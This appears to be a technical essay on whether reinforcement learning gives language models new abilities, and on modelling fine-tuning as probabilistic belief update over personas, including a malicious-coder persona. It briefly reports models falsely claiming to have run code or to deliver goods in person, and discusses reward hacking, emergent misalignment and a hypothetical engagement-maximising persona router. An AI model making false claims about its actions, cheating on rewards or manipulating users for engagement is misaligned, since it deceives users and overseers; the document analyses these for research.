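*Composition-RL* (2026) chained mathematics problems so that the answer to one became an input to the next. Models trained on chains of two did much better on chains of three than models trained on the separate problems. Accuracy rose from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. But a model that already solves 40% of the longer chains doesn't lack the ability, so this is better evidence for improvement than for a new skill.

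Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used the game Countdown, where players combine given numbers to reach a target. RL training generalised to larger sets of numbers and to arrangements of operations not seen in training, but some lopsided arrangements stayed difficult throughout.

Other results are less favourable. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often exceeded 69% accuracy on each of two mathematical skills after training on them separately, but usually failed on problems that needed both. Accuracy mostly stayed near zero on problems that needed a new kind of strategy. The results may differ because of the training data. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on combined tasks carries over to single skills better than the reverse. Models seem to need practice at combining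 skills, which they don't get from training on each skill separately.

### Which stage supplied the ability?

Nobody knows exactly what a commercial model saw in pretraining, so it is hard to tell whether it learned something new in a later stage. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) avoids this problem by using an invented arithmetic in which shuffled symbols stand for the numbers 0 to 10. In each problem, the model must either find the result of a series of operations or work back from the result to the starting number.

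They first used supervised fine-tuning to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B one or both of two strategies on problems with two to five steps. Forward reasoning applies the operations in order, and backward reasoning undoes them from the end. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine steps.

| Strategies taught | Accuracy on short problems, before reinforcement learning | Accuracy on long problems, after it |
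|---|---|---|
| Forward only | about 80% | about 60% |
| Backward only | about 80% | about 50% |
| Both | about 80% | at least 95% |

The three models looked equally good before reinforcement learning, but only one had both strategies. It had been picking between them at random, and it learned to use forward reasoning on the first kind of problem and backward reasoning on the second. If z in the mixture formula stands for a strategy instead of a persona, training changed the weights w(z | x) separately for each kind of prompt. It also changed the components somewhat, since the model made fewer mistakes than before when it picked the right strategy. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategy emerge.

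*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) separates the effects of the training stages in another controlled setting. Mid-training is an extra stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning. With the same total computation, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on hard, unfamiliar tasks. The models generalised to rare contexts only if pretraining had included them, though a little exposure was enough. Both studies suggest that reinforcement learning can find a behaviour only if earlier training has made it probable enough.

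### When the base model never succeeds

The strongest evidence for a new ability would be a task on which the base model always fails and the trained model succeeds. In practice, researchers can only observe that the base model failed in every sample. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time still has about a 1 in 13 chance of failing all 256 of 256 attempts. In a large set of hard problems, several such failures would occur by chance, and the base model would seem to lack an ability it has.

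Factual recall is a useful comparison because a model can't work out an obscure fact by combining skills. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning made correct answers to factual questions much easier to sample. The trained models clearly outperformed the base models with up to 64 attempts per question, but the gap narrowed as the number of attempts approached 256. The base models apparently already contained the facts but produced them with low probability.

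The results are different for agents, which act in an environment over many turns and see the effect of each action. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested small models on programming, tool use, database queries and a grid game. The trained models stayed ahead of the pretrained ones as k increased.

To find out why, Zhu and colleagues compared the next actions of the base and trained versions of a 4-billion-parameter model in identical situations. The trained model's action was better in only 47% of programming situations and 43% of situations in the grid game, but after a deliberately inserted mistake it was better about two-thirds of the time. When both models continued from the same mistake in the grid game, the trained model succeeded 51% of the time and the base model 39%. The trained model's advantage shrank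 or reversed when the agents had few turns and so little chance to recover.

In a separate test of agents at a computer terminal, the base model assigned the trained model's individual actions nearly as much probability as it assigned its own. But the trained model assigned a whole successful run about 10⁹⁹ times as much probability as the base model did. This ratio includes the model's written reasoning, so much of it may reflect changes in wording. Even so, many small changes can add up to a course of action that the base model would almost never complete, much as in the nine-step problem. This is probably creation by Li and Liu's definition, even though each action was already plausible under the base model.

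### Ciphers and chess

Marks and colleagues say it is "very poorly understood" how far later training only elicits what a model learned in pretraining. They cite studies of ciphers and chess on either side of the question, but these studies concern fine-tuning in general, not reinforcement learning specifically.

Guo, Sleight and Roger (2026), in *All Code, No Thought*, fine-tuned and prompted up to ten models to solve mathematics problems while writing their reasoning in each of 28 ciphers. The models reasoned well in common ciphers such as rot13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Even frontier models struggled to reason in obscure ciphers, though they could accurately translate the same text into English. They could read the cipher and do the mathematics, but had trouble doing both at once. Accuracy was higher for ciphers that appeared more often in pretraining data,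 and it improved only slowly with more fine-tuning. This suggests that models can be taught new abilities, but that teaching them takes a lot of training.

The chess study, by Donoway and colleagues (2025), is the one that Marks and colleagues cite as evidence of abilities learned from scratch.

Telling the two cases apart takes more than a comparison of scores, because a hidden ability and a missing one can look the same before training. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much a model has to absorb from its training examples:

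EDL = Σ_i ℓ_i − n · L

Here n is the number of training examples, ℓ_i measures in bits how badly the model predicts the i-th answer just before training on it, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples. The result, called excess description length, is roughly how much information training moved from the data into the model.

Suppose two models train on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 1 bit per answer, and both end at 0.1 bits. The first reaches that level after ten examples, so its total loss is 10 + 990 × 0.1 = 109 bits, which is 9 bits more than if it had started at 0.1. The second improves gradually and averages 0.5 bits per answer, so its total is 500 bits, an excess of 400. The first model probably only had to recognise which of its abilities to use, while the second had much more to learn.

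*Bits That Count* reports this kind of difference in real models. When an ability was already latent, a few bits from a single example were often enough to reach a large part of the best performance. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half the gain from full fine-tuning. So few parameters can hardly store a complex new skill, which means the skill must mostly have been there already. The measure applies directly to supervised examples, but the information is harder to count in reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own examples.

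### Far more reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can create abilities in a network that starts with none. Marks and colleagues point out that networks with random initial parameters have learned to play chess, shogi and Go better than any human, without seeing a human game. They could start from zero skill because a random player sometimes beats another random player, so there were wins to reward from the beginning, and their opponents improved as they did.

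Reinforcement learning may come closer to giving language models new abilities as developers scale it up, and the pass@k studies don't rule this out. The largest model in Yue and colleagues' tests had 32 billion parameters, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues' runs lasted 500 to 1,000 steps. The studies' results cover particular training recipes on small and medium-sized models, so they don't set an upper limit for frontier systems, whose developers use far more reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues expect the view that later training only elicits existing abilities to become less accurate as that training grows.

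### Ability and character

A model can gain a new ability without gaining a new persona. Suppose reinforcement learning taught a model to find a kind of security hole that no programmer in its pretraining data knew about. The careful helper H would report the hole, and the malicious coder M would exploit it. The ability would be new to both personas, but their weights would still determine how the model used it.

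Reinforcement learning can also give a model a new aim without adding abilities. For example, it could produce a router that switches personas to keep users engaged, using only skills from pretraining.

Pass@k curves, composition tests, ciphers and chess puzzles measure whether a model can produce a correct answer, and the results would be the same whether a kind or a malicious persona wrote that answer. Findings on emergent misalignment, persona vectors and the Assistant axis concern the model's character, so they don't show whether it can solve problems it couldn't solve before.

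There is some evidence that a human-like character can survive extensive reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues mention that o3, which OpenAI trained to reason by reinforcement learning, sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. It seems unlikely that any reward favoured these claims, but a persona based on human authors would make them naturally. Marks and colleagues also had the impression that their persona model did not get worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, when developers greatly expanded this kind of training. That is only an impression, and it concerns character, so the models could still have gained many new abilities.

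The same rewards can affect both a model's abilities and its character. If cheating earns points on a difficult programming task, training may improve the model's programming while giving more weight to a dishonest persona. A developer could check for this by saving checkpoints throughout a long run and measuring each one's pass@k on problems the base model almost never solves, along with its answers to moral questions unrelated to the training tasks. If pass@k rose far above the base model's while the moral answers stayed the same, training would have added an ability without changing the model's character.

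## Which tools of probabilistic dynamic logic carry over to training?

A developer would like to predict what a training run will do to the model before paying for the run. Reduction axioms make this possible for lexicographic upgrades, because they translate any statement about the new ranking into one about the old ranking. But a ranking doesn't determine how often the model answers a user as the malicious coder. Van Benthem and colleagues extended the method to probabilities in the paper that also discusses Jeffrey's rule.

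Probabilistic dynamic logic can describe reweighting exactly, but gradient descent violates several of its assumptions. One of these violations looks impossible to fix without describing the network itself.

### Three probabilities in one update

In an example from an early version of the paper, a parent thinks it is as likely as not that three-year-old Mary took a cookie, and asks her. If Mary took it, she says yes with probability 0.3 and otherwise says no. If she didn't take it, she always says no. Mary mumbles her answer, and the parent is 80% confident that it was a yes.

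Van Benthem and colleagues distinguish three kinds of probability here. Prior probabilities concern the situation, in this case whether Mary took the cookie. Occurrence probabilities concern how likely each event is in each situation, such as Mary saying yes if she took it. Observation probabilities concern which event the observer has just witnessed. The update multiplies all three:

| Possibility | Prior | Occurrence | Observation | Product |
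|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took it and said yes | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.12 |
| Took it and said no | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.07 |
| Didn't take it and said no | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.10 |

The products add up to 0.29. Mary took the cookie in the first two rows, which account for 0.19, so the parent should now think there is about a 66% chance that she took it.

For a situation s and an event e, the rule is

P_new(s, e) = P(s) · pre(s, e) · P_obs(e) / N

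where pre(s, e) is the occurrence probability and N is the sum of the products over all pairs. This is a probabilistic version of product update, so the new possibilities are pairs of a situation and an event. The occurrence probabilities depend on a list of mutually exclusive statements called preconditions, such as "Mary took the cookie". (The full rule also covers several agents with probabilities about one another, which persona weights don't need.)

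Product update combines observation probabilities with prior probabilities, rather than making them the final probabilities as Jeffrey's rule would. In another example, a hypochondriac reads about a disease that affects one person in 100,000. A certain gland is swollen in 97% of people with the disease and in nobody else. He feels the gland but can't tell whether it is swollen, so he gives "swollen" and "normal" 50% each. Under product update, his probability of having the disease stays at one in 100,000, because he has learned nothing. Under Jeffrey's rule, the final probability that the gland is swollen would be 50%. Since only people with the disease have a swollen gland, his probability of having the disease would then be at least 50%.

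### Personas as preconditions

Van Benthem and colleagues had conversation, observation and learning in mind, not language models. Applying their rule to fine-tuning takes a mapping that isn't in their work. A natural one is:

| In the logic | In fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Precondition | Persona z is the source of the responses |
| Prior probability | The persona weight w(z \| x) |
| Event | A training sample |
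| Occurrence probability | The chance p(y \| x, z) that persona z would write it |
| Observation probability | Doubt about what the sample shows |

If there is no doubt about the sample, the rule is ordinary Bayesian conditioning. As before, one insecure sample moves the weight of the careful helper H from 0.70 to 0.07, the careless coder C from 0.25 to 0.52, and the malicious coder M from 0.05 to 0.41. If a scanner flags the sample as insecure and the developer gives its verdict an observation probability of 0.8, the weights of H, C and M instead become 0.56, 0.31 and 0.13. At 0.5 they wouldn't change, as in the hypochondriac example.

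However, it is the developer who may be unsure what a text shows, and the network trains on the exact text regardless. If the events are exact texts, the observation probability is 1 for the text in the dataset, so the factor disappears. The observation probability can help a developer forecast the effect of a badly labelled dataset, but it doesn't correspond to anything in supervised training.

### Exponents as training strength

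Rudolf Carnap pointed out in the 1950s that learners can differ in how much they trust past experience and new observations. Suppose someone gives a proposition a probability of 0.1, then makes an observation that indicates it with probability 0.9. Product update raises the probability to 0.5. A very conservative person might stay at 0.1, and a very impressionable one might go to 0.9.

To allow for such differences, van Benthem and colleagues give each of the three factors an exponent between 0 and 1. They call the exponents α, β and γ, but here κ replaces β, which already stands for the strength of the KL penalty. If φ is the precondition that is true in situation s, then

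P_new(s, e) ∝ P(s | φ) · P(φ)^α · pre(s, e)^κ · P_obs(e)^γ

(In the formal definition, the second factor is printed as P(s)^α. That must be a slip, because setting every exponent to 1 wouldn't then give back the original rule.)

The formula splits the prior in two so that the exponent α affects only the preconditions. For example, someone who distrusts their earlier beliefs about a disease has no reason to doubt where they parked the car. The ratios inside each precondition stay fixed whatever the exponents, so the weighted rule is rigid.

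With the exponents at (1, 1, 1), the rule is product update. At (1, 0, 0), it keeps the prior and ignores all evidence except events that rule out a possibility. At (0, 0, 1), it uses only the observation probabilities and becomes Jeffrey's rule if each cell of the partition has its own signal. In the dark room example, dropping the prior raises the probability of "dark" from 2/3 to 3/4. Jeffrey's rule can be applied to a training set with a given share of insecure code only if the preconditions are kinds of response, not personas.

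In the persona mapping, the exponents can stand for the strength of training. The table shows the effect of one insecure sample when there is no doubt about what the sample shows.

| α (prior) | κ (likelihood) | H | C | M | Harmful wishes on unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 21% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 31% |
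| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 40% |

Bayes' rule updates too fast to match real training, and a small κ slows the updates. A smaller α reduces the influence of the pretrained weights, which favors M here because M started with so little weight.

Reinforcement learning gives both exponents a definite meaning. Suppose each persona's reward is the logarithm of its likelihood. With only a KL penalty of strength β, the optimum has α = 1 and κ = 1/β, so the second row describes a penalty of 10. Developers sometimes also add an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability evenly. If the bonus has strength τ, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

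α = β/(β + τ) and κ = 1/(β + τ)

With β and τ both at 0.5, this is the third row.

The weighted rule fits supervised training less well, getting the direction of each change right but not the proportions. With α at 1, an insecure sample raises the log-odds of M against H by κ log 80 and those of M against C by κ log 4, so the first change is 3.2 times the second for any κ. But in a small gradient step on the personas' scores, the log-odds of M against H rise about ten times as much as those of M against C. No choice of κ reproduces that step, even with fixed components.

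Adjusting κ doesn't help in the long run either. With enough data, any positive κ leads to the same weights as Bayes' rule, whereas supervised training moves towards the frequencies in the data.

### Calculating the result in advance

Suppose the developer wants to know whether M will have a weight of at least 0.4 after one insecure sample. By Bayes' rule, its new weight will be

0.80 P(M) / [0.01 P(H) + 0.20 P(C) + 0.80 P(M)]

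where the probabilities on the right are the ones before training. The denominator is positive, so we can multiply both sides by it. The statement "after the sample, P(M) ≥ 0.4" is therefore equivalent to this statement about the untrained model:

0.80 P(M) ≥ 0.4 [0.01 P(H) + 0.20 P(C) + 0.80 P(M)]

With the original weights, the left side is 0.040 and the right side is 0.4 × 0.097 = 0.0388, so the statement is barely true.

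This is what a reduction axiom does for probabilities. It also explains a technical feature of the language. A simpler language might allow only statements such as "P(M) = 0.05", about one probability at a time. No statement of that kind can replace the inequality. If M starts at 0.05 and C at 0.25, M reaches 0.4. If M starts at 0.05 and C at 0.30, it doesn't, because C also explains insecure code fairly well. The language therefore has to include linear inequalities, which compare a weighted sum of several probabilities with a number. Collecting the terms turns the condition into one:

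0.48 P(M) − 0.08 P(C) − 0.004 P(H) ≥ 0

Further samples only change the coefficients. Suppose the developer finds one insecure program in the data and wants to know how many secure ones would bring M's weight back to its starting value of 0.05 or lower. The weight is still 0.15 after one secure program but falls to 0.04 after two. If the persona model is right, the developer can work this out without training anything.

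Van Benthem and colleagues prove that such translations always exist. Adding the reduction axioms to any complete set of axioms for fixed probabilities gives a complete set for changing probabilities. The proof requires little of the original logic beyond linear inequalities with suitable coefficients.

The exponent κ causes no difficulty here because it only changes the constants. With κ at 0.1, the coefficients 0.01, 0.20 and 0.80 become about 0.63, 0.85 and 0.98. An α of 0.5 is harder to handle because the translation then contains the square root of P(M), which no linear inequality can express. The method still works in principle, but it needs a richer language and a complete logic for that language.

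Events that every persona considers impossible are also a problem. N is then zero and the rule gives every possibility a probability of zero, so the result is no longer a probability distribution. *Dynamic Epistemic Logic Meets Probability* (van Benthem, 2009) lists these zero-probability events among the open issues. The problem rarely arises for language models, because they give almost every text a positive probability.

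Baltag and Smets's rule, which includes both reweighting and a form of lexicographic upgrade, covers such surprises. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a complete set of axioms for the rule's language as an open question, so logicians have a complete method for calculating backwards only with the less general rule.

### Which assumptions hold in training?

The logic assumes a fixed, finite list of preconditions. Product update can enlarge the set of possibilities, but only by splitting the old ones according to what happened, as when "M" becomes "M, and the sample was insecure". It never adds a new persona. A fine enough list can approximate a continuous space of traits fairly well, but product update cannot represent a new or altered component, and there is evidence that fine-tuning produces both.

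The logic also assumes that the agent doesn't forget. For the version without probabilities, van Benthem reports a theorem that repeated product update describes exactly the agents who have perfect recall and learn only from the events they observe. But a neural network can lose an old skill while learning a new one, even when nothing in the new data counts against the old skill.

The developer also has to know the occurrence probabilities, and small errors in them can change the answer. If M inserts vulnerabilities 70% of the time instead of 80%, its weight after one sample is 0.38, and the statement that it reaches 0.4 becomes false. It would be safer to calculate with a range of probabilities and trust only the conclusions that hold across the whole range.

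Jeffrey's rule also works only if its cells are plain facts. Van Benthem and colleagues explain that a statement about the agent's own probabilities can change its truth value during the update. "M wrote this sample" is a plain fact, but "this response is unlike what the model usually writes" can become false during training, because training changes what the model usually writes. Rewards that compare a response with the model's other responses, as in GRPO, raise the same difficulty. Product update can handle such preconditions because its reduction axioms distinguish what was true before the event from what is true after it.

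In dynamic epistemic logic, agents learn from an event what must have been true for it to happen. A supervised example can likewise be evidence about its author, but a reward or a target frequency is more like a command.

The most damaging assumption is that the outcome depends only on the current probabilities and the event. Logicians make this precise with bisimulation, a way of matching two models so closely that no statement in the language is true in one and false in the other. Van Benthem and colleagues note that under their rule, two models that match before an update also match after the same update.

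Gradient descent can make networks with such matching outputs diverge. Suppose a network has two parameters, a and b, and writes insecure code with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−ab)). One copy has a = 1 and b = 1, and another has a = 10 and b = 0.1. Since ab is 1 in both, they both write insecure code 73% of the time. A gradient step towards insecure code adds 0.01b to a and 0.01a to b, which raises ab to 1.02 in the first copy and 2.00 in the second. The first copy still writes insecure code about 73% of the time, but the second now does so 88% of the time.

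The copies' current probabilities were identical, so no formula about those probabilities could have predicted both results. Persona weights wouldn't help, because we can add any number of personas to both copies and keep their probabilities identical. With Adam or a similar optimiser, the result also depends on stored averages of past gradients. A reduction axiom for real training would therefore have to refer to the parameters and the optimiser's state.

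### A logic whose models are networks

Kisby, Blanco and Moss took this route for a much simpler learning rule in *What Do Hebbian Learners Learn?* (2024). In their logic, the network replaces the set of possible worlds, and a formula stands for a set of neurons. If "bird" stands for the neurons that represent birds, then "typically, birds fly" is true when activating those neurons eventually activates the ones for flying.

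The network learns by Hebb's rule, which strengthens the connection between two neurons whenever both are active. Kisby and colleagues repeat the rule on one input until further repetition makes no difference to which neurons activate which. They then prove an equation for the result. Write Prop(B) for all the neurons that input B eventually activates, and Reach(S) for all those connected to a set S by some path, whatever the strengths of the connections. After training on A, input B activates

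Prop(B ∪ (Prop(A) ∩ Reach(Prop(A) ∩ Prop(B))))

This expression refers only to the network before training. It starts from the neurons that A and B both activate, follows every path from them, and keeps only the neurons on those paths that belong to A's pattern. These neurons are then added to the input B. If A and B activate no neurons in common, training on A has no effect on B.

Suppose "bird" activates "flies", and "penguin" activates "bird" but also has a strong negative connection that stops "flies" from activating. After enough training on "bird", the connection from "bird" to "flies" outweighs the negative one, and the network treats penguins as flying. The equation predicts this, because "bird" is active for both inputs and leads to "flies". Like a lexicographic upgrade, the training overrides any opposing connection, however strong. Kisby and colleagues call it a kind of plausibility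 upgrade but leave open exactly how it relates to the established ones.

The equation yields reduction axioms, and a computer has checked the main proofs. Kisby and colleagues describe the result as the first completeness theorem for any learning rule on neural networks, but it depends on a complete set of axioms for the untrained network, which they don't yet have. With such axioms, an engineer could build a network that provably keeps a given property after learning. *The Logic of Hebbian Learning*, an earlier paper by Kisby, Blanco and Moss, had shown only that certain axioms for Hebbian learning are correct.

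None of this applies directly to a language model. The neurons are either on or off, signals never travel in loops, and every neuron has a connection to every neuron in all later layers. The learning has no targets or errors to correct, and the connection strengths would grow without limit if it continued. The theorem also covers only the end point, so it can't describe a single step. In slides on the work, Kisby lists as a topic for the future the question of what kind of preference upgrade backpropagation is. (Backpropagation is the usual method of calculating gradients in a network.)

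Hebbian learning may be closer to gradient descent than it seems. Koplow, Poggio and Ziyin (2025), in *Emergence of Hebbian Dynamics in Regularized Non-Local Learners*, study how Hebbian behaviour can appear in networks that don't use Hebb's rule. But the axioms rely on repeating one exact rule until nothing changes, so a resemblance between two kinds of training isn't enough to transfer them.

### Describing backpropagation as revision

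More recent work does address backpropagation. Aravanis (2025), in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*, considers networks whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1, so a sentence of ordinary logic can express the function each output computes. For example, a network that outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1 represents the belief "p and q". Training it to output 1 when either input is 1 weakens this belief to "p or q", perhaps with "p" as an intermediate step.

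Aravanis models such sequences with lexicographic revision and with moderate contraction, a matching operation for giving up a belief. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to treating real training as a lexicographic upgrade. The model describes how the network's beliefs change, but it can predict those changes only if someone can say beforehand which sentence each training step adds or removes. Revision and contraction together can describe very many sequences, so a good fit is weak evidence that the network works this way. The outputs also have no probabilities, and two networks that compute the same function can still learn differently.

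Aravanis also discusses work by Schwind and colleagues, who use belief revision to build a learning system rather than to describe an existing one. They replace the all-at-once upgrade with improvement operators, which make gradual changes and tolerate noisy data. Their models were competitive with standard methods at sorting examples into two classes.

*Łukasiewicz Logic with Actions for Neural Networks training* (2025) treats training as an action in a logic where statements can be partly true. Its small experiment, on a network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output, yields both a number and a formula for the trained network. One of the paper's theorems is that if an update step is under way, the network hasn't reached the final pass through the data. This could help someone verify a training program, but not predict what the network will learn.

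### The logic inside a preference loss

Logic can also describe a training method's objective without describing how the network reaches it. *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (Richardson, Srikumar and Sabharwal, 2024) does this for direct preference optimisation and its many variants. These methods train on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, and each method has its own loss function.

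Richardson and colleagues treat "the model deems this response valid" as a proposition and use the model's probability for the response as the probability that the proposition is true. They then translate the loss into a formula. A product of probabilities becomes "and", one minus a probability becomes "not", and a sum becomes "or" if the alternatives exclude each other. Several losses turn out to share one core formula:

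if the model deems the loser valid, it deems the winner valid

The ORPO and CPO losses differ in which cases they count. Suppose the model gives the winner a probability of 0.20 and the loser 0.05. ORPO counts only cases where exactly one response is valid. The winner alone is valid with probability 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19, and the loser alone with probability 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04. The formula holds in the first case and fails in the second, so its probability among these cases is 0.19/0.23, or 83%. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. CPO also counts cases where both responses are valid, once for the winner and once for the loser. It therefore compares 0.20 with 0.05 directly, which gives 0.20/0.25, or 80%.

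Direct preference optimisation adds the reference model, and its formula becomes two rules. If the winner is valid under the reference model and the loser is valid under the trained model, the winner should also be valid under the trained model. If the winner is valid under the reference model but the loser is not, the loser should not be valid under the trained model. Richardson and colleagues find the formula sensible, but find the restriction on which cases count hard to justify from first principles.

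The translation also shows that a model can satisfy the core formula by rejecting the loser without accepting the winner, because an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false. If training lowers the winner from 0.20 to 0.10 and the loser from 0.05 to 0.01, the CPO score improves from 80% to 91% although the winner has become half as probable. A lexicographic upgrade in favour of the winner would never lower the winner, so these losses require something weaker than re-ranking responses to match raters' preferences.

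Once losses are written as formulas, one can compare them by entailment. If one loss has strictly stronger requirements than another, its value is never lower. One can also list untried losses. Richardson and colleagues calculate that there are at most 4.3 billion variants of direct preference optimisation, many of them meaningless or redundant. They trained a half-billion-parameter model on four new losses, and the best one beat CPO in 52% of comparisons. The result is modest, but it shows that the search is feasible.

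The method deliberately leaves out optimisation, so the formula describes which models would score well but not which of them gradient descent will find. The model before training enters the formula only through the reference model, so the method provides no reduction axioms.

### A verdict on each tool

In the table, "usable" means the tool gives correct answers about real training if the measurements are right. An "approximation" needs checking against a training run.

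| Tool | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Separating priors, likelihoods and doubt about the data | Usable | It shows a developer what to measure before training. |
| Linear inequalities | Usable | They express limits on several measured persona weights at once. |
| Formulas for preference losses | Usable | They reveal what a loss rewards, including loopholes. |
| Product update | Approximation | It assumes fixed components and overstates how much each sample counts. |
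| Exponents for training strength | Approximation | They match ideal reinforcement learning, but only the direction of supervised training. |
| Jeffrey's rule as the case (0, 0, 1) | Approximation | It suits training that runs until the model reaches a target, if ratios inside the cells hold steady. |
| Reduction axioms for persona weights | Approximation | The algebra is exact, but the forecast is only as good as the update rule behind it. |
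| Reduction axioms for Hebbian networks | Lost | Language models break almost every condition of the theorem. |
| Complete axioms for training in terms of outputs alone | Lost | Models with identical outputs can respond differently to the same data. |
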